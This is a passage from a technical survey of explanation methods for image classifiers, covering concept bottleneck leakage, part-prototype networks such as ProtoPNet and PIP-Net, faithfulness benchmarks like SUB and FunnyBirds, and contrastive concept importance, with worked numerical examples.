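Small patches let researchers trace each score to a place in the image. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch with the highest score lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels wide. When they trained the BagNet-33 model on species labels, this was true for 80% of head concepts, but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model mostly predicted the colour of a wing or tail from the head, which identifies the species well. Training on per-image labels changed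 the figures to 59%, 46% and 8%. Restricting the network to small patches therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the right ones, and the choice of labels also matters.

They also tested both models, trained on species labels, by blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes and measuring how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts. The first two comparison columns are calculated from their figures.

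| Model | Right part blurred | Random area blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Predicted species changed after blurring the right part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 model | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 19.4% |

The BagNet-33 scores range from −1 to 1 and the CEM scores from 0 to 1, so scores are comparable only within a row. Blurring the relevant part lowers the CEM's score barely more than blurring an unrelated part. The predicted species changes in about one case in five, so the model uses the blurred region, but its concept scores don't reflect this. The BagNet-33 model responds much more strongly, largely because of the head. Its scores fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred and by only 0.135 for other parts.

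*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* ran related tests on post-hoc bottlenecks. Its presence measure checks the concepts that contribute most to a prediction against CUB's labels. The top concept was present in 49.3% of test images, and in 55.4% of those where the model predicted the species correctly. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

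The measure may be too strict for some explanations. A contribution is a score times a weight, so a negative score and a negative weight make a positive contribution. If the lack of a white throat is evidence for a species, "white throat" can rank first, and the measure counts this as an error. Such evidence isn't rare in other bottleneck models. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues found that 23% of LF-CBM's top-five contributions came from absent concepts.

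The location measure checks whether the centre of the right body part falls in the region where the concept is most active. The centre fell in this region for 13.3% of the top concepts when the region covered a twelfth of the image, and for 59.0% when it covered half. Randomly placed regions of these sizes would contain a given point 8.3% and 50% of the time, so these concept maps locate parts only slightly better than chance.

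### Birds with one attribute swapped

Tests on ordinary photographs can't easily separate "blue crown" from "blue jay", because nearly every blue jay has a blue crown. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *SUB* by generating images of birds that don't exist, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator given only this description tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, so the researchers generated two images in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown, and kept them similar during the early steps so that the crown carried over. A vision-language model and human checkers removed unsuccessful images. The benchmark has 38,400 images covering 33 species and 768 combinations of species and attribute.

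For each image, Bader and colleagues checked whether a model detected the new attribute and whether it still reported the old one. They tested bottleneck models on the 17 attributes that are also among the 112 standard concepts. The third column is calculated from their results.

| Model | Detects new attribute | Still reports old attribute | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training, species labels | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
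| Joint training, species labels | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent training, per-image labels | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Separate model for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The figure for people on CUB is the agreement between crowd workers' labels for single images and the majority label of the species.

The models with the highest concept accuracy on CUB predict the old, invisible attribute more often than the new, visible one, as they would if their concept predictions encoded the species. Bader and colleagues stress that no model detects the new attribute more often than a coin toss would, but a model that rarely predicts "present" will miss most new attributes even if its few positive predictions are right. The difference between the first two columns of figures is more informative. Only the CEM predicts new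 attributes clearly more often than old ones.

The two teams trained different CEMs, which may explain why the CEM did well here even though blurring barely changed its scores in the audit. The audit's CEM had a concept accuracy of 94.9% on CUB, compared with 81.3% here, so it may have relied more on the species code.

The swapped birds also test CLIP, the source of LF-CBM's concept scores. When CLIP and related models had to choose one option, such as one crown colour, they picked the new attribute in 39–47% of cases and the old one in 18–27%. People picked the new attribute in 92% of cases, and random choice would pick it in 9%. Training on huge collections of images and captions helps, but doesn't remove the tendency to infer an attribute from the species.

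### When leakage is harmless or necessary

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage is not always a defect, because real concept sets are usually incomplete and a model then needs some additional information to be accurate. For example, if two bee species differ only in the shape of a leg that no concept describes, a bottleneck model without leakage could only guess between them. The paper calls such leakage benign if users can still correct the concepts effectively, and it cites evidence that a model with leakage can be accurate and still allow effective correction.

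An incomplete concept set also makes leakage more likely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that models tend to encode missing concepts in the scores of the concepts they do have. Fine-grained tasks probably increase this risk, because the detail that separates two similar species is easy to leave out.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign and describe CUB as a dataset with an incomplete concept set. They object to crediting accuracy to the concepts before anyone knows where it comes from. The location of the extra information matters when a user corrects a concept. If the score for "orange tip" also encodes the shape of the leg, correcting that score also erases the information about the leg. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a direct connection from the image to the class for whatever the concepts miss. An explanation could then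 show the connection's contribution as a separate unnamed amount, like the residual in IBD, although a corrected concept might still influence the class through that connection as well.

### What ImageNet and Places365 cannot reveal

On ImageNet and Places365, concept sets usually come from a language model, and no person has labelled which concepts each image shows. LF-CBM's concepts include "loud music" and "location", which no image can show directly. Researchers can still measure class accuracy and the number of effective concepts, or have people or other models judge the explanations, as in CBX-Bench. They can also replace the concepts with meaningless ones, a test that requires no concept labels.

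*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used terms from Wikipedia's article on Roman law and random strings as concepts for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One of the vision-language models it examined gave high scores to both relevant concepts and random strings. A high score from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the image shows the concept.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the names of VLG-CBM's bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" but kept each concept assigned to the same species. It shows examples in which the model still predicts the right species from only one or two of these phrases. This happens because VLG-CBM labels each training image by searching only for the concepts of that image's class. If "bird pizza" is on only one species' list, only images of that species can get the label, so the phrase becomes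 another name for the species.

Limiting the number of effective concepts does not prevent this, because a single concept that stands for the whole class is enough to identify it. Some of VLG-CBM's lead at NEC = 5 may therefore come from its labelling. VLG-CBM labels ImageNet and Places365 the same way, so the problem can arise there too. Searching every image for every concept would remove the labels' direct link to the class, but it would take much more computation.

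The table compares what the available annotations allow:

| Possible failure | Test | CUB | ImageNet and Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label uses information outside the concept scores | Predict the class from the scores alone | possible | possible |
| The concept names make no difference | Use random words or directions | possible | possible |
| The model reports a concept that the image lacks | Compare with per-image concept labels | possible | labels missing |
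| Accuracy exceeds what the concepts can explain | Predict the class from true per-image concepts | possible | labels missing |
| The evidence comes from the wrong part | Compare with part positions, or blur the part | possible | possible for some ImageNet classes |
| The score follows the class when the attribute changes | Swap one attribute | possible with SUB | no equivalent to SUB |

The ImageNet classes in the fifth row come from PartImageNet, which outlines the parts of objects in 158 classes. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* combines 40 of these classes with written descriptions of each part, and does the same for 70 CUB species. It measures how well the regions that a vision-language model finds for a description overlap with the true part, and combines the results for classes seen and not seen in training into one score. In the setting with the lowest scores, the paper's modified CLIP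 scored 35.7% on the ImageNet classes and DINOv3.txt scored 34.0%. On the birds, DINOv3.txt scored 29.3% and the modified CLIP scored 20.8%. The test compares how well image models find parts and doesn't evaluate finished explanations. Because the descriptions come from a language model, it can show that a model picked out the wrong region, but not that a particular animal lacks the described feature.

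For scenes, the outlined objects in ADE20K could partly fill the gap. A bottleneck trained on Places365 could classify ADE20K's images. If it explains a kitchen by "stove", researchers could check whether a stove is in the image and whether the score falls when they blur it. This would work only for concepts that match ADE20K's labels, which excludes many descriptions that language models write.

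## Part-prototype networks and annotated object parts

A part-prototype network explains a label by listing parts of the image that resemble parts of training photographs, such as a bird's head that resembles a head in a training photograph, so nobody has to name concepts. The explanation can still mislead. A prototype may match the head in one photograph and the tail in the next, which researchers look for using the part positions in CUB. The highlighted region may also not be where the evidence came from, which they look for using altered or artificial images.

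### How ProtoPNet reaches a class score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and tested it on CUB and Stanford Cars. The backbone, followed by two small extra layers, turns a bird photograph into a 7 by 7 feature map. Each species has ten prototypes, 2,000 in all. For each prototype $p_j$, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance to the feature vector $z_r$ of every region, converts the distances into similarities and keeps the largest:

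$$d_{jr}^2 = \lVert z_r - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad g_j = \max_r\, \log\frac{d_{jr}^2+1}{d_{jr}^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the match is exact. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a squared distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.21, 0.01 gives 4.61, 0.1 gives 2.40 and 1 gives 0.69. Similarity falls fastest near an exact match, halving by a squared distance of 0.01.

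The class score is a weighted sum of the values $g_j$. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Suppose species A and B have one head prototype and one wing prototype each. In a new photograph, the best matches have squared distances of 0.01 and 0.1 for A's prototypes and 1 for both of B's. The scores are then

$$s_A = 4.6 + 2.4 - 0.5\,(0.7+0.7) = 6.3, \qquad s_B = 0.7+0.7-0.5\,(4.6+2.4) = -2.1$$

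Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the class weights stay fixed. Its loss adds two terms to the usual classification loss. One pulls at least one region of each training image towards a prototype of the image's class, and the other pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage moves the prototypes onto feature vectors of real image parts. Chen and colleagues proved that this step doesn't change a correct and sufficiently confident prediction if the prototypes move only a little. The third stage adjusts the class weights and drives the negative ones towards zero, because an image's lack of resemblance to one class is a poor explanation for assigning it to another.

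To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the image's size and draws a rectangle around the highest values. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation pairs the bird's head with a prototypical head (similarity 6.499) and its wing with a prototypical wing (4.392). On cropped CUB images, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of an ordinary classifier with the same backbone.

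### Shared prototypes, channels and codebooks

In ProtoPNet, every prototype belongs to one class, so two species with the same striped wing each need their own prototype for it. ProtoPool still compares by distance, but it lets classes share prototypes and learns during training which prototypes to assign to which class. On CUB, it uses 202 prototypes instead of 2,000.

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer et al., 2023) addresses another weakness of learning prototypes from class labels. If a class consists of pictures that contain either a sun or a dog, training draws all of them towards the same prototypes, and one prototype may end up matching both suns and dogs, which a person would not see as similar.

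PIP-Net uses each channel of the feature map as a prototype instead of having separate prototype vectors. A channel is one position in every region's feature vector. In each region, a softmax across the channels makes their values positive and sum to 1, which encourages the region to belong to a single prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest value anywhere in the image. PIP-Net scores each class by multiplying the presence scores by nonnegative class weights and adding the results. If an image contains none of the known parts, every class scores close to zero and the network can abstain.

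Before it learns the classes, PIP-Net learns to treat two altered versions of the same image alike. If $z'_r$ and $z''_r$ are the softmax values of matching regions in the two versions, the loss for that region is

$$L_r = -\log\,(z'_r \cdot z''_r)$$

With two channels, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a loss of 0.30, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 1.71. Two identical vectors of (0.5, 0.5) still give 0.69, because the loss is zero only when both versions assign the region entirely to the same prototype. A second term penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images, since the network could otherwise assign every region to one prototype.

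*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the backbone unchanged and learns a codebook, a fixed-length list of vectors called codes, usually about ten per class. The method assigns each region's feature vector to the code with the highest cosine similarity, and training moves each code towards its assigned vectors. This stage uses no class labels. A second stage keeps the codebook fixed and learns non-negative class weights, which turn presence scores into class scores as in PIP-Net. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% accuracy on CUB, against 88.4% for the ordinary classifier.

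Janusz and colleagues describe their codes as grounded in the training data. This grounding is less direct than in ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are exact copies of feature vectors from training images. A code ends up near the average of many vectors, and the explanation illustrates it with the closest training regions.

Freezing the backbone almost halved the training time per epoch. But *OPAL* (2026) objects that methods of this kind cannot change the features they explain, so those features limit the quality of the prototypes. One of ProtoQuant's results fits this objection. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted codes per species, accuracy on CUB fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, and further training brought it back to 86.1%. The evidence for a species was evidently spread over many codes in the frozen feature space, which makes explanations long.

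### Consistency, stability and purity

If a prototype represents a beak, it should match the beak in every photograph. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) bases two measures on this expectation. Both draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels, about a tenth of the image, around the point where the prototype matches best, then use CUB's annotations to find which of the 15 body parts lie inside it.

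For the consistency score, let $a_{ji}$ be the share of test images of prototype $j$'s class in which part $i$ lies in the box. A prototype is consistent if at least one part reaches 80%, and the score is the share of consistent prototypes among all $M$:

$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\max_i a_{ji} \ge 0.8\}$$

Suppose a species has 30 test images. A prototype whose box contains the beak in 25 of them (83%) is consistent. A prototype whose box contains the beak in 18 and a wing in the other 12 is not, because its most frequent part, the beak, appears in only 60% of the images.

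The stability score is the share of images in which the box contains the same parts before and after random noise is added, averaged over all prototypes. The parts must match exactly. If the box first contains the beak and an eye, then moves slightly and also takes in the forehead, the image counts as unstable even though the prototype is still on the head.

Nauta and colleagues measure a prototype's purity using only the ten images most similar to it. They cut a patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each image and calculate how often the patches contain the centre of the same body part. If seven of the ten patches contain an eye and no other part appears more often, the purity is 0.7.

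The table gives results on CUB. Huang and colleagues measured consistency and stability with a ResNet-34, while Nauta and colleagues measured purity with ResNet backbones, so the purity scores in the last column are not matched to the other columns by backbone. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift relative to one another, and TesNet compares vectors by their dot product instead of their distance.

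| Network | Consistency | Stability | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 0.14 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 0.46 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 0.36 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | – |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | – |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | – |
| PIP-Net | – | – | 0.65 |

Across five backbones, between 15.1% and 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed the consistency test. The five older networks ranked in the same order on consistency with every backbone, which makes this one of the steadier rankings in this literature. The stability ranking varied more. With VGG19, ProtoPNet scored 60.4% and TesNet 58.2%, the reverse of their order in the table.

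ProtoPool is more consistent than ProtoPNet with all five backbones, but ProtoPNet has higher purity. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a ranking on the same dataset and task, possibly because purity covers only the ten best matches, while consistency covers every test image of a class. A prototype's strong matches may fall on the same part while its weak matches fall on different ones.

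The consistency score probably favours some body parts over others. Several of CUB's 15 parts, including the eyes, beak, crown and throat, lie close together on the head, so a box near the head will often contain the same part across images. CUB also lists the left and right wing separately. If the score also treats them as separate parts, a prototype that always matches the visible wing will count as inconsistent when the birds face in different directions.

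Purity also doesn't fully capture whether a prototype is understandable. Nauta and colleagues note that a prototype for "anything bright blue" can make sense to a person without corresponding to one body part. Conversely, ten patches can all contain a wing without showing whether its colour, pattern or shape matters. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes with no clear concept.

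Huang and colleagues also found that similar classes cause a problem in training. One ProtoPNet prototype for the chipping sparrow tended to match the wing, but training penalised it for matching the almost identical wing of the field sparrow. To address this, they computed each class score only from the class's own prototypes. In their revised ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34, this raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%. It also let similar species have similar prototypes, raising the average number of close counterparts a prototype had in other species from 3.9 to 8.5.

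Unrelated classes rarely share a part, so this conflict should be weaker on a broad task. The gap between ProtoPNet and networks that avoid the conflict might then shrink or disappear. The experiments on CUB cannot test this prediction.

### What the feature map does to purity

With ConvNeXt-Tiny as the backbone, PIP-Net reached a purity of 0.93, far above any other network that Nauta and colleagues tested. They had also changed the backbone to produce a finer feature map. Janusz and colleagues considered this an unfair advantage and tested PIP-Net with the usual 7 by 7 map:

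| Network | Backbone | Feature map | Trained part of the backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 26 × 26 | all | 0.93 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 28 × 28 | all | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, variant by Janusz and colleagues | not stated | 7 × 7 | last stage | 0.34 |
| ProtoQuant | not stated | 7 × 7 | none | 0.47 |

The drop from 0.93 to 0.34 has at least two possible causes, a coarser map and less training of the backbone. (Janusz and colleagues list their variant under "frozen backbone", but write that they trained the backbone's last stage.)

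The coarser map could lower the purity score even if the network recognises parts equally well. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 7 by 7 map has regions 32 pixels wide, the same width as the patches that the purity score examines. If a bird's eye lies near the border between two regions, a small shift can move it from one patch to the other. With a 26 by 26 map, the possible patches are only about 8 pixels apart, so one of them will have the eye near its centre.

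Less training could matter just as much, especially for PIP-Net. Its prototypes are the backbone's channels, so it can create a new prototype only by changing the backbone. ProtoQuant adds a codebook and depends less on such changes. ProtoPNet's purity is only 0.46 with a 7 by 7 map and a fully trained backbone, which hints that the map matters, but ProtoPNet also learns its prototypes differently.

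The backbone also has a large effect. Replacing ConvNeXt-Tiny with ResNet-50 lowered PIP-Net's purity by 0.28, even though the map became slightly finer. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train the same backbone fully with a 7 by 7 map and train only its last stage with a 26 by 26 map. Until then, PIP-Net's lead over ProtoQuant cannot be attributed to its explanation method.

### Changing the image outside the highlighted region

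A prototype can match at the beak in every image and still depend on pixels elsewhere, because the feature vector at the beak's position carries information from most of the image. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test for this without part annotations. They take the prototype that matches an image most strongly and draw a rectangle around the top tenth of its similarity map. Then they alter only the pixels outside the rectangle, in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the match. If the match depended only on pixels inside the rectangle, these changes would not affect it.

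Location change is the share of the area covered by the old and new rectangles together that they do not have in common. If they share 60% of it, the location change is 40%. Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's similarity, so a fall from 4 to 3 is 25%. The test also records how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one, and the classifier's accuracy before and after. These are the results with a ResNet-34:

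| Network and dataset | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool, CUB | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree, CUB | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet, CUB | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, Stanford Cars | 35.3% | 28.4% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| TesNet, Stanford Cars | 15.3% | 1.8% | 91.8% | 86.6% |

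All four networks fail to some degree, but in different ways. ProtoPool's rectangle moves the most, while its accuracy falls the least. TesNet does better than ProtoPNet on every measure for both birds and cars, so two networks can keep the same ranking when the domain changes, although both tasks are fine-grained.

Part of TesNet's advantage may come from its similarity formula. When Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from TesNet's training, its results stayed about the same, which led them to suspect that its use of the dot product was responsible. ProtoPNet instead uses a logarithm, which reacts strongly to small changes in distance near an exact match. With the numbers used earlier, a rise in squared distance from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the similarity from 4.61 to 3.93, or by 15%. Activation change therefore reflects a network's similarity scale as well as where its evidence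 lies. The fall in accuracy is easier to compare, but deliberately chosen pixel changes also fool ordinary classifiers, and the test includes none to show how much of the fall is normal.

The backbone also affects this test. ProtoPNet's activation change on CUB fell from 23.7% to 7.0% when Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG16, whose feature vectors each draw on a smaller area of the image.

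They also tried two remedies during training. One covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The other adds a loss that keeps a prototype's similarity map the same when everything outside the highlighted area is hidden. On CUB, the random rectangles alone nearly solved ProtoPNet's problem, and accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 77.0% under the test. On Stanford Cars they didn't help, and accuracy still fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Adding the loss reduced the fall to less than two points. Birds and cars are both fine-grained tasks, so this difference must come from something other than granularity, such as the images or the training settings.

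Janusz and colleagues ran the test on newer networks. ProtoQuant's accuracy fell by only 0.35 points with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, and by 1.73 points with ConvNeXt-Tiny. InfoDisent, another prototype method for frozen backbones, had a location change of 0.37%, but its accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 67.2%. A highlighted region can therefore stay in place while the prediction changes, so location change alone is a weak sign of faithfulness.

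### FunnyBirds

Altering pixels shows that something outside the rectangle matters, but not which part of the bird does. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a dataset of 50 artificial bird species in which they can remove a whole part and render the image again. All the species share a body, and each has its own combination of parts, chosen from 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects.

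Hesse and colleagues avoid the unrealistic images of ordinary deletion tests by including birds with missing parts in the training set. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of them count as correct. Because the classifier has been trained on birds without tails, the drop in the class score when a tail is removed is a fair estimate of how much the classifier relied on the tail.

The main test of correctness compares these falls with the importance that an explanation gives to each part. It uses the rank correlation $\rho$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

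$$\text{SD} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose removing the beak lowers the classifier's score most, followed by the wings, tail, eyes and feet. An explanation that swaps the beak and wings but ranks the other parts correctly has $\rho = 0.9$ and a score of 0.95. Random orderings score 0.5 on average. Other tests check whether the prediction stays the same when only the supposedly important parts remain, whether it changes when those parts are removed, and whether the explanation includes parts that don't affect it.

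ProtoPNet did poorly on correctness. Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 image patches that it had matched with prototypes. Only 51% touched the same kind of part as the prototype, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird. 18.5% touched four or five parts. Patches that large are likely to share a part with the prototype by accident, so the 51% may overstate how well ProtoPNet matches parts.

To compare prototypes with heat maps and other kinds of explanation, the benchmark converts each explanation into one importance score per part. Hesse and colleagues warn that there may be no single correct way to do this, so comparisons between kinds of explanation need caution. They also found that the ranking of heat-map methods changed with the backbone.

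Recent work uses FunnyBirds to test prototypes on top of frozen networks. ProtoQuant, which is meant for foundation models (large networks trained once for many uses), scored 0.73 overall, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. This score averages correctness, completeness and the ability to tell classes apart. For this test, however, Janusz and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that Hesse and colleagues supply with the benchmark. The result supports ProtoQuant's way of building explanations, but it doesn't show whether a foundation model's features separate a beak from a wing.

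FunnyBirds could also help to isolate granularity, because the number of parts that two species share directly measures their similarity. Nine species could differ only in their tails, and another nine could share far fewer parts, with the same kind of images and annotations and the same number of classes in both tasks. The contrast would be limited, because there are only three kinds of eyes, so at most three species can differ from one another in every part, and all of them would still be birds with the same body.

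### Part annotations beyond birds

Researchers need part annotations to compute consistency, stability and purity, but Stanford Cars, the second standard dataset for part-prototype networks, and most broad datasets lack them. Nauta and colleagues point out that the early networks were designed for fine-grained tasks. There was therefore little reason to annotate parts in datasets for broad tasks.

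Annotations alone would not make the measures comparable, because broad classes share few parts. Consistency is easier to transfer than purity, since it checks each prototype only on images of its own class. Purity uses a prototype's strongest matches from any class. On CUB, all of these matches show birds, which share the same list of parts. On a broad dataset, a shared prototype for dark round shapes might match a car's wheel and an animal's eye. This prototype would count as impure, although a person might understand it at once. Scenes are harder still, because a kitchen has no fixed set of parts that every photograph should contain.

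PartImageNet, with its outlined object parts, is the main exception. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on it with a ConvNeXt backbone. Accuracy was 85%, against 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt, and purity was 92%. This looks almost identical to the 0.93 on CUB, but the two figures measure different things:

| | CUB | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | the ten strongest matches | all images with a presence score above 0.5 |
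| Requirement | the patch contains the centre of the part | the patch overlaps the outlined part |
| Annotated parts | 15 points on a bird | outlined areas, such as a head or body |

Examining every clear match makes the test on PartImageNet stricter, but accepting any overlap makes it easier, particularly for large parts. For example, a patch almost anywhere on a snake will overlap its body. A random patch on the object would therefore score well above zero, by an amount that depends on the number and size of the annotated parts. Reporting that baseline for both datasets would show how much better the prototypes do than random patches.

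Nauta and colleagues tested no method other than PIP-Net on PartImageNet, so their result cannot be used to rank methods. Huang and colleagues report that their own network performed best on PartImageNet as well as on CUB and Stanford Cars. This is some evidence that a network that performs best on fine-grained datasets can also do so on a broader one, though it comes from the team that designed the network.

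PartImageNet would allow a more direct test. Its classes include similar ones, such as several kinds of snake, and dissimilar ones, such as bottles and aeroplanes. Researchers could train the same networks on a set of similar classes and on an equally large set of dissimilar ones, using the same definition of purity and feature map for both. The spatial misalignment test needs no part annotations, so they could run it on these sets or on any broad dataset.

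## Explaining a class against a similar class

A prototype that lands on the same body part in every image still explains little if two species look alike there. When classes are similar, "why this class?" and "why this class rather than that one?" have different answers. A contrastive explanation answers the second question by identifying what made the classifier prefer the predicted class to a particular alternative, called the foil. In an example from *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), a spout may be enough to explain why an object is a teapot rather than a vase, although it does not fully explain what makes the object a teapot.

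### Husky or malamute

Huskies and malamutes are both sled dogs with thick coats. Suppose a classifier's feature vector has only three numbers, which stand for a thick coat, blue eyes and a tail curled over the back. These are made-up weights for the two classes, and their difference:

$$w_H = (4, 2, 1), \qquad w_M = (4, -1, 2), \qquad w_H - w_M = (0, 3, -1)$$

For an image with the feature values (2, 1, 1), the concepts contribute as follows:

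| Concept | To the husky score | To the malamute score | To the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick coat | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Curled tail | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **9** | **2** |

The coat adds 8 of the husky's 11 points but none of its lead over the malamute. The tail raises the husky score, but it raises the malamute score more. An explanation of the husky score alone would rank the coat first and list the tail as evidence for "husky".

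If the foil were "piano", with a weight of 0 for all three features, the contributions to the difference would be 8, 2 and 1, the same as for the husky score. The two questions can therefore have the same answer on a broad task, but their answers differ more as the classes share more features.

Trained classifiers also have pairs of classes with similar weights. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared class weights by cosine similarity, which is 0.76 for the husky and malamute above. Most pairs had low similarity, but a class typically had a few close counterparts. The blue grosbeak and the grandala, for example, are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the standard heat maps for the two species were nearly identical and highlighted mostly the body.

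### Contrastive concept importance

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply the same subtraction to discovered concepts. They explain a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As in CRAFT, non-negative matrix factorisation finds the concepts, ten for each target class. The method then divides the margin, meaning the target's score minus the foil's, among these concepts. It uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the margin as the concept amounts grow from zero to their values in the image. If only the linear final layer remains, the slope is constant, and the importance of concept $i$ for target $a$ and foil $b$ is

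$$\text{CCI}_i = u_i\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot v_i$$

where $u_i$ is the amount of the concept in the image and $v_i$ is its concept vector. A positive value favours the target and a negative one favours the foil, a direction that CRAFT's Sobol indices don't show.

Each value also splits into an effect on the target's score and an effect on the foil's, which separates shared evidence from irrelevant evidence. In the example, the coat's 0 is 8 − 8, while a concept that affects neither class would have 0 − 0.

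The classifier often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. One of the ten beagle concepts strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for the beagle score but mattered much less for the choice between the two breeds. When the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with beagles less often, more of the ten concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts from the features. This moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing two random concepts did. The rankings also did better than rankings by ordinary importance for the target class, most clearly for concepts that favour the foil. Some of this success follows from the test's design, as in any deletion test just before a linear layer. Because the factorisation loses information, Visser and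 colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the values and rely mainly on their order and sign.

### The specificity test

A concept that separates beagles from foxhounds may also separate dogs from everything else. To measure this, Visser and colleagues remove the two most important contrastive concepts and compare the effect on two margins. One is the margin $M_{a,b}$ between target and foil. The other is the margin $M_G$ between a broader group $G$, such as "dog", and all ImageNet classes outside it. The specificity score is

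$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\Delta M_{a,b}|}{|\Delta M_{a,b}| + |\Delta M_G| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 0.5 means that both margins changed by similar amounts, and a low score means that the concepts mostly carried evidence for the group. The score of a group is $\log \sum_{k \in G} e^{s_k}$, which is close to the highest class score in it.

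Suppose the husky and the malamute are the only dogs, and the three features don't affect the scores of the other classes. Removing the coat leaves the margin between the breeds at 2 but lowers the dog group's score by 8, so the specificity is 0. Removing the blue eyes changes the margin by 3 and lowers the group's score only from 11.13 to 10.31, so the specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.81) = 0.79.

Visser and colleagues ran the test for 12 target classes from across the ImageNet hierarchy, including the beagle, and moved the foil progressively further away in WordNet. For the beagle and the foxhound, specificity was low when the group was "dog" or "carnivore". It rose for broader groups and tended to rise for more distant foils. The same pattern appeared across the target classes, with consistently positive values of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

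The method is therefore least specific for close pairs, where a contrastive explanation is most useful. The ten beagle concepts may be too coarse to distinguish the breeds. But some of the pattern would appear with any concepts. If removing concepts changes the feature vector by $\delta$, the margin changes by $(w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta$, which tends to be small when the two weight vectors are similar. Visser and colleagues compared their ranking with random concepts in the deletion test but not in this one. Using that baseline here would measure how much the choice of concepts adds to the specificity score. The rise for broader groups may also be due to their size, since a group such as "organism" contains hundreds of classes that can keep its score high when dog features disappear.

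Another weakness is that the concepts come only from the target class. If foxhounds have a marking that beagles lack, the beagle concepts may not cover it, so the explanation can't include its absence. Visser and colleagues suggest using concepts that all classes share, such as those from a sparse autoencoder.

### The same idea in heat maps

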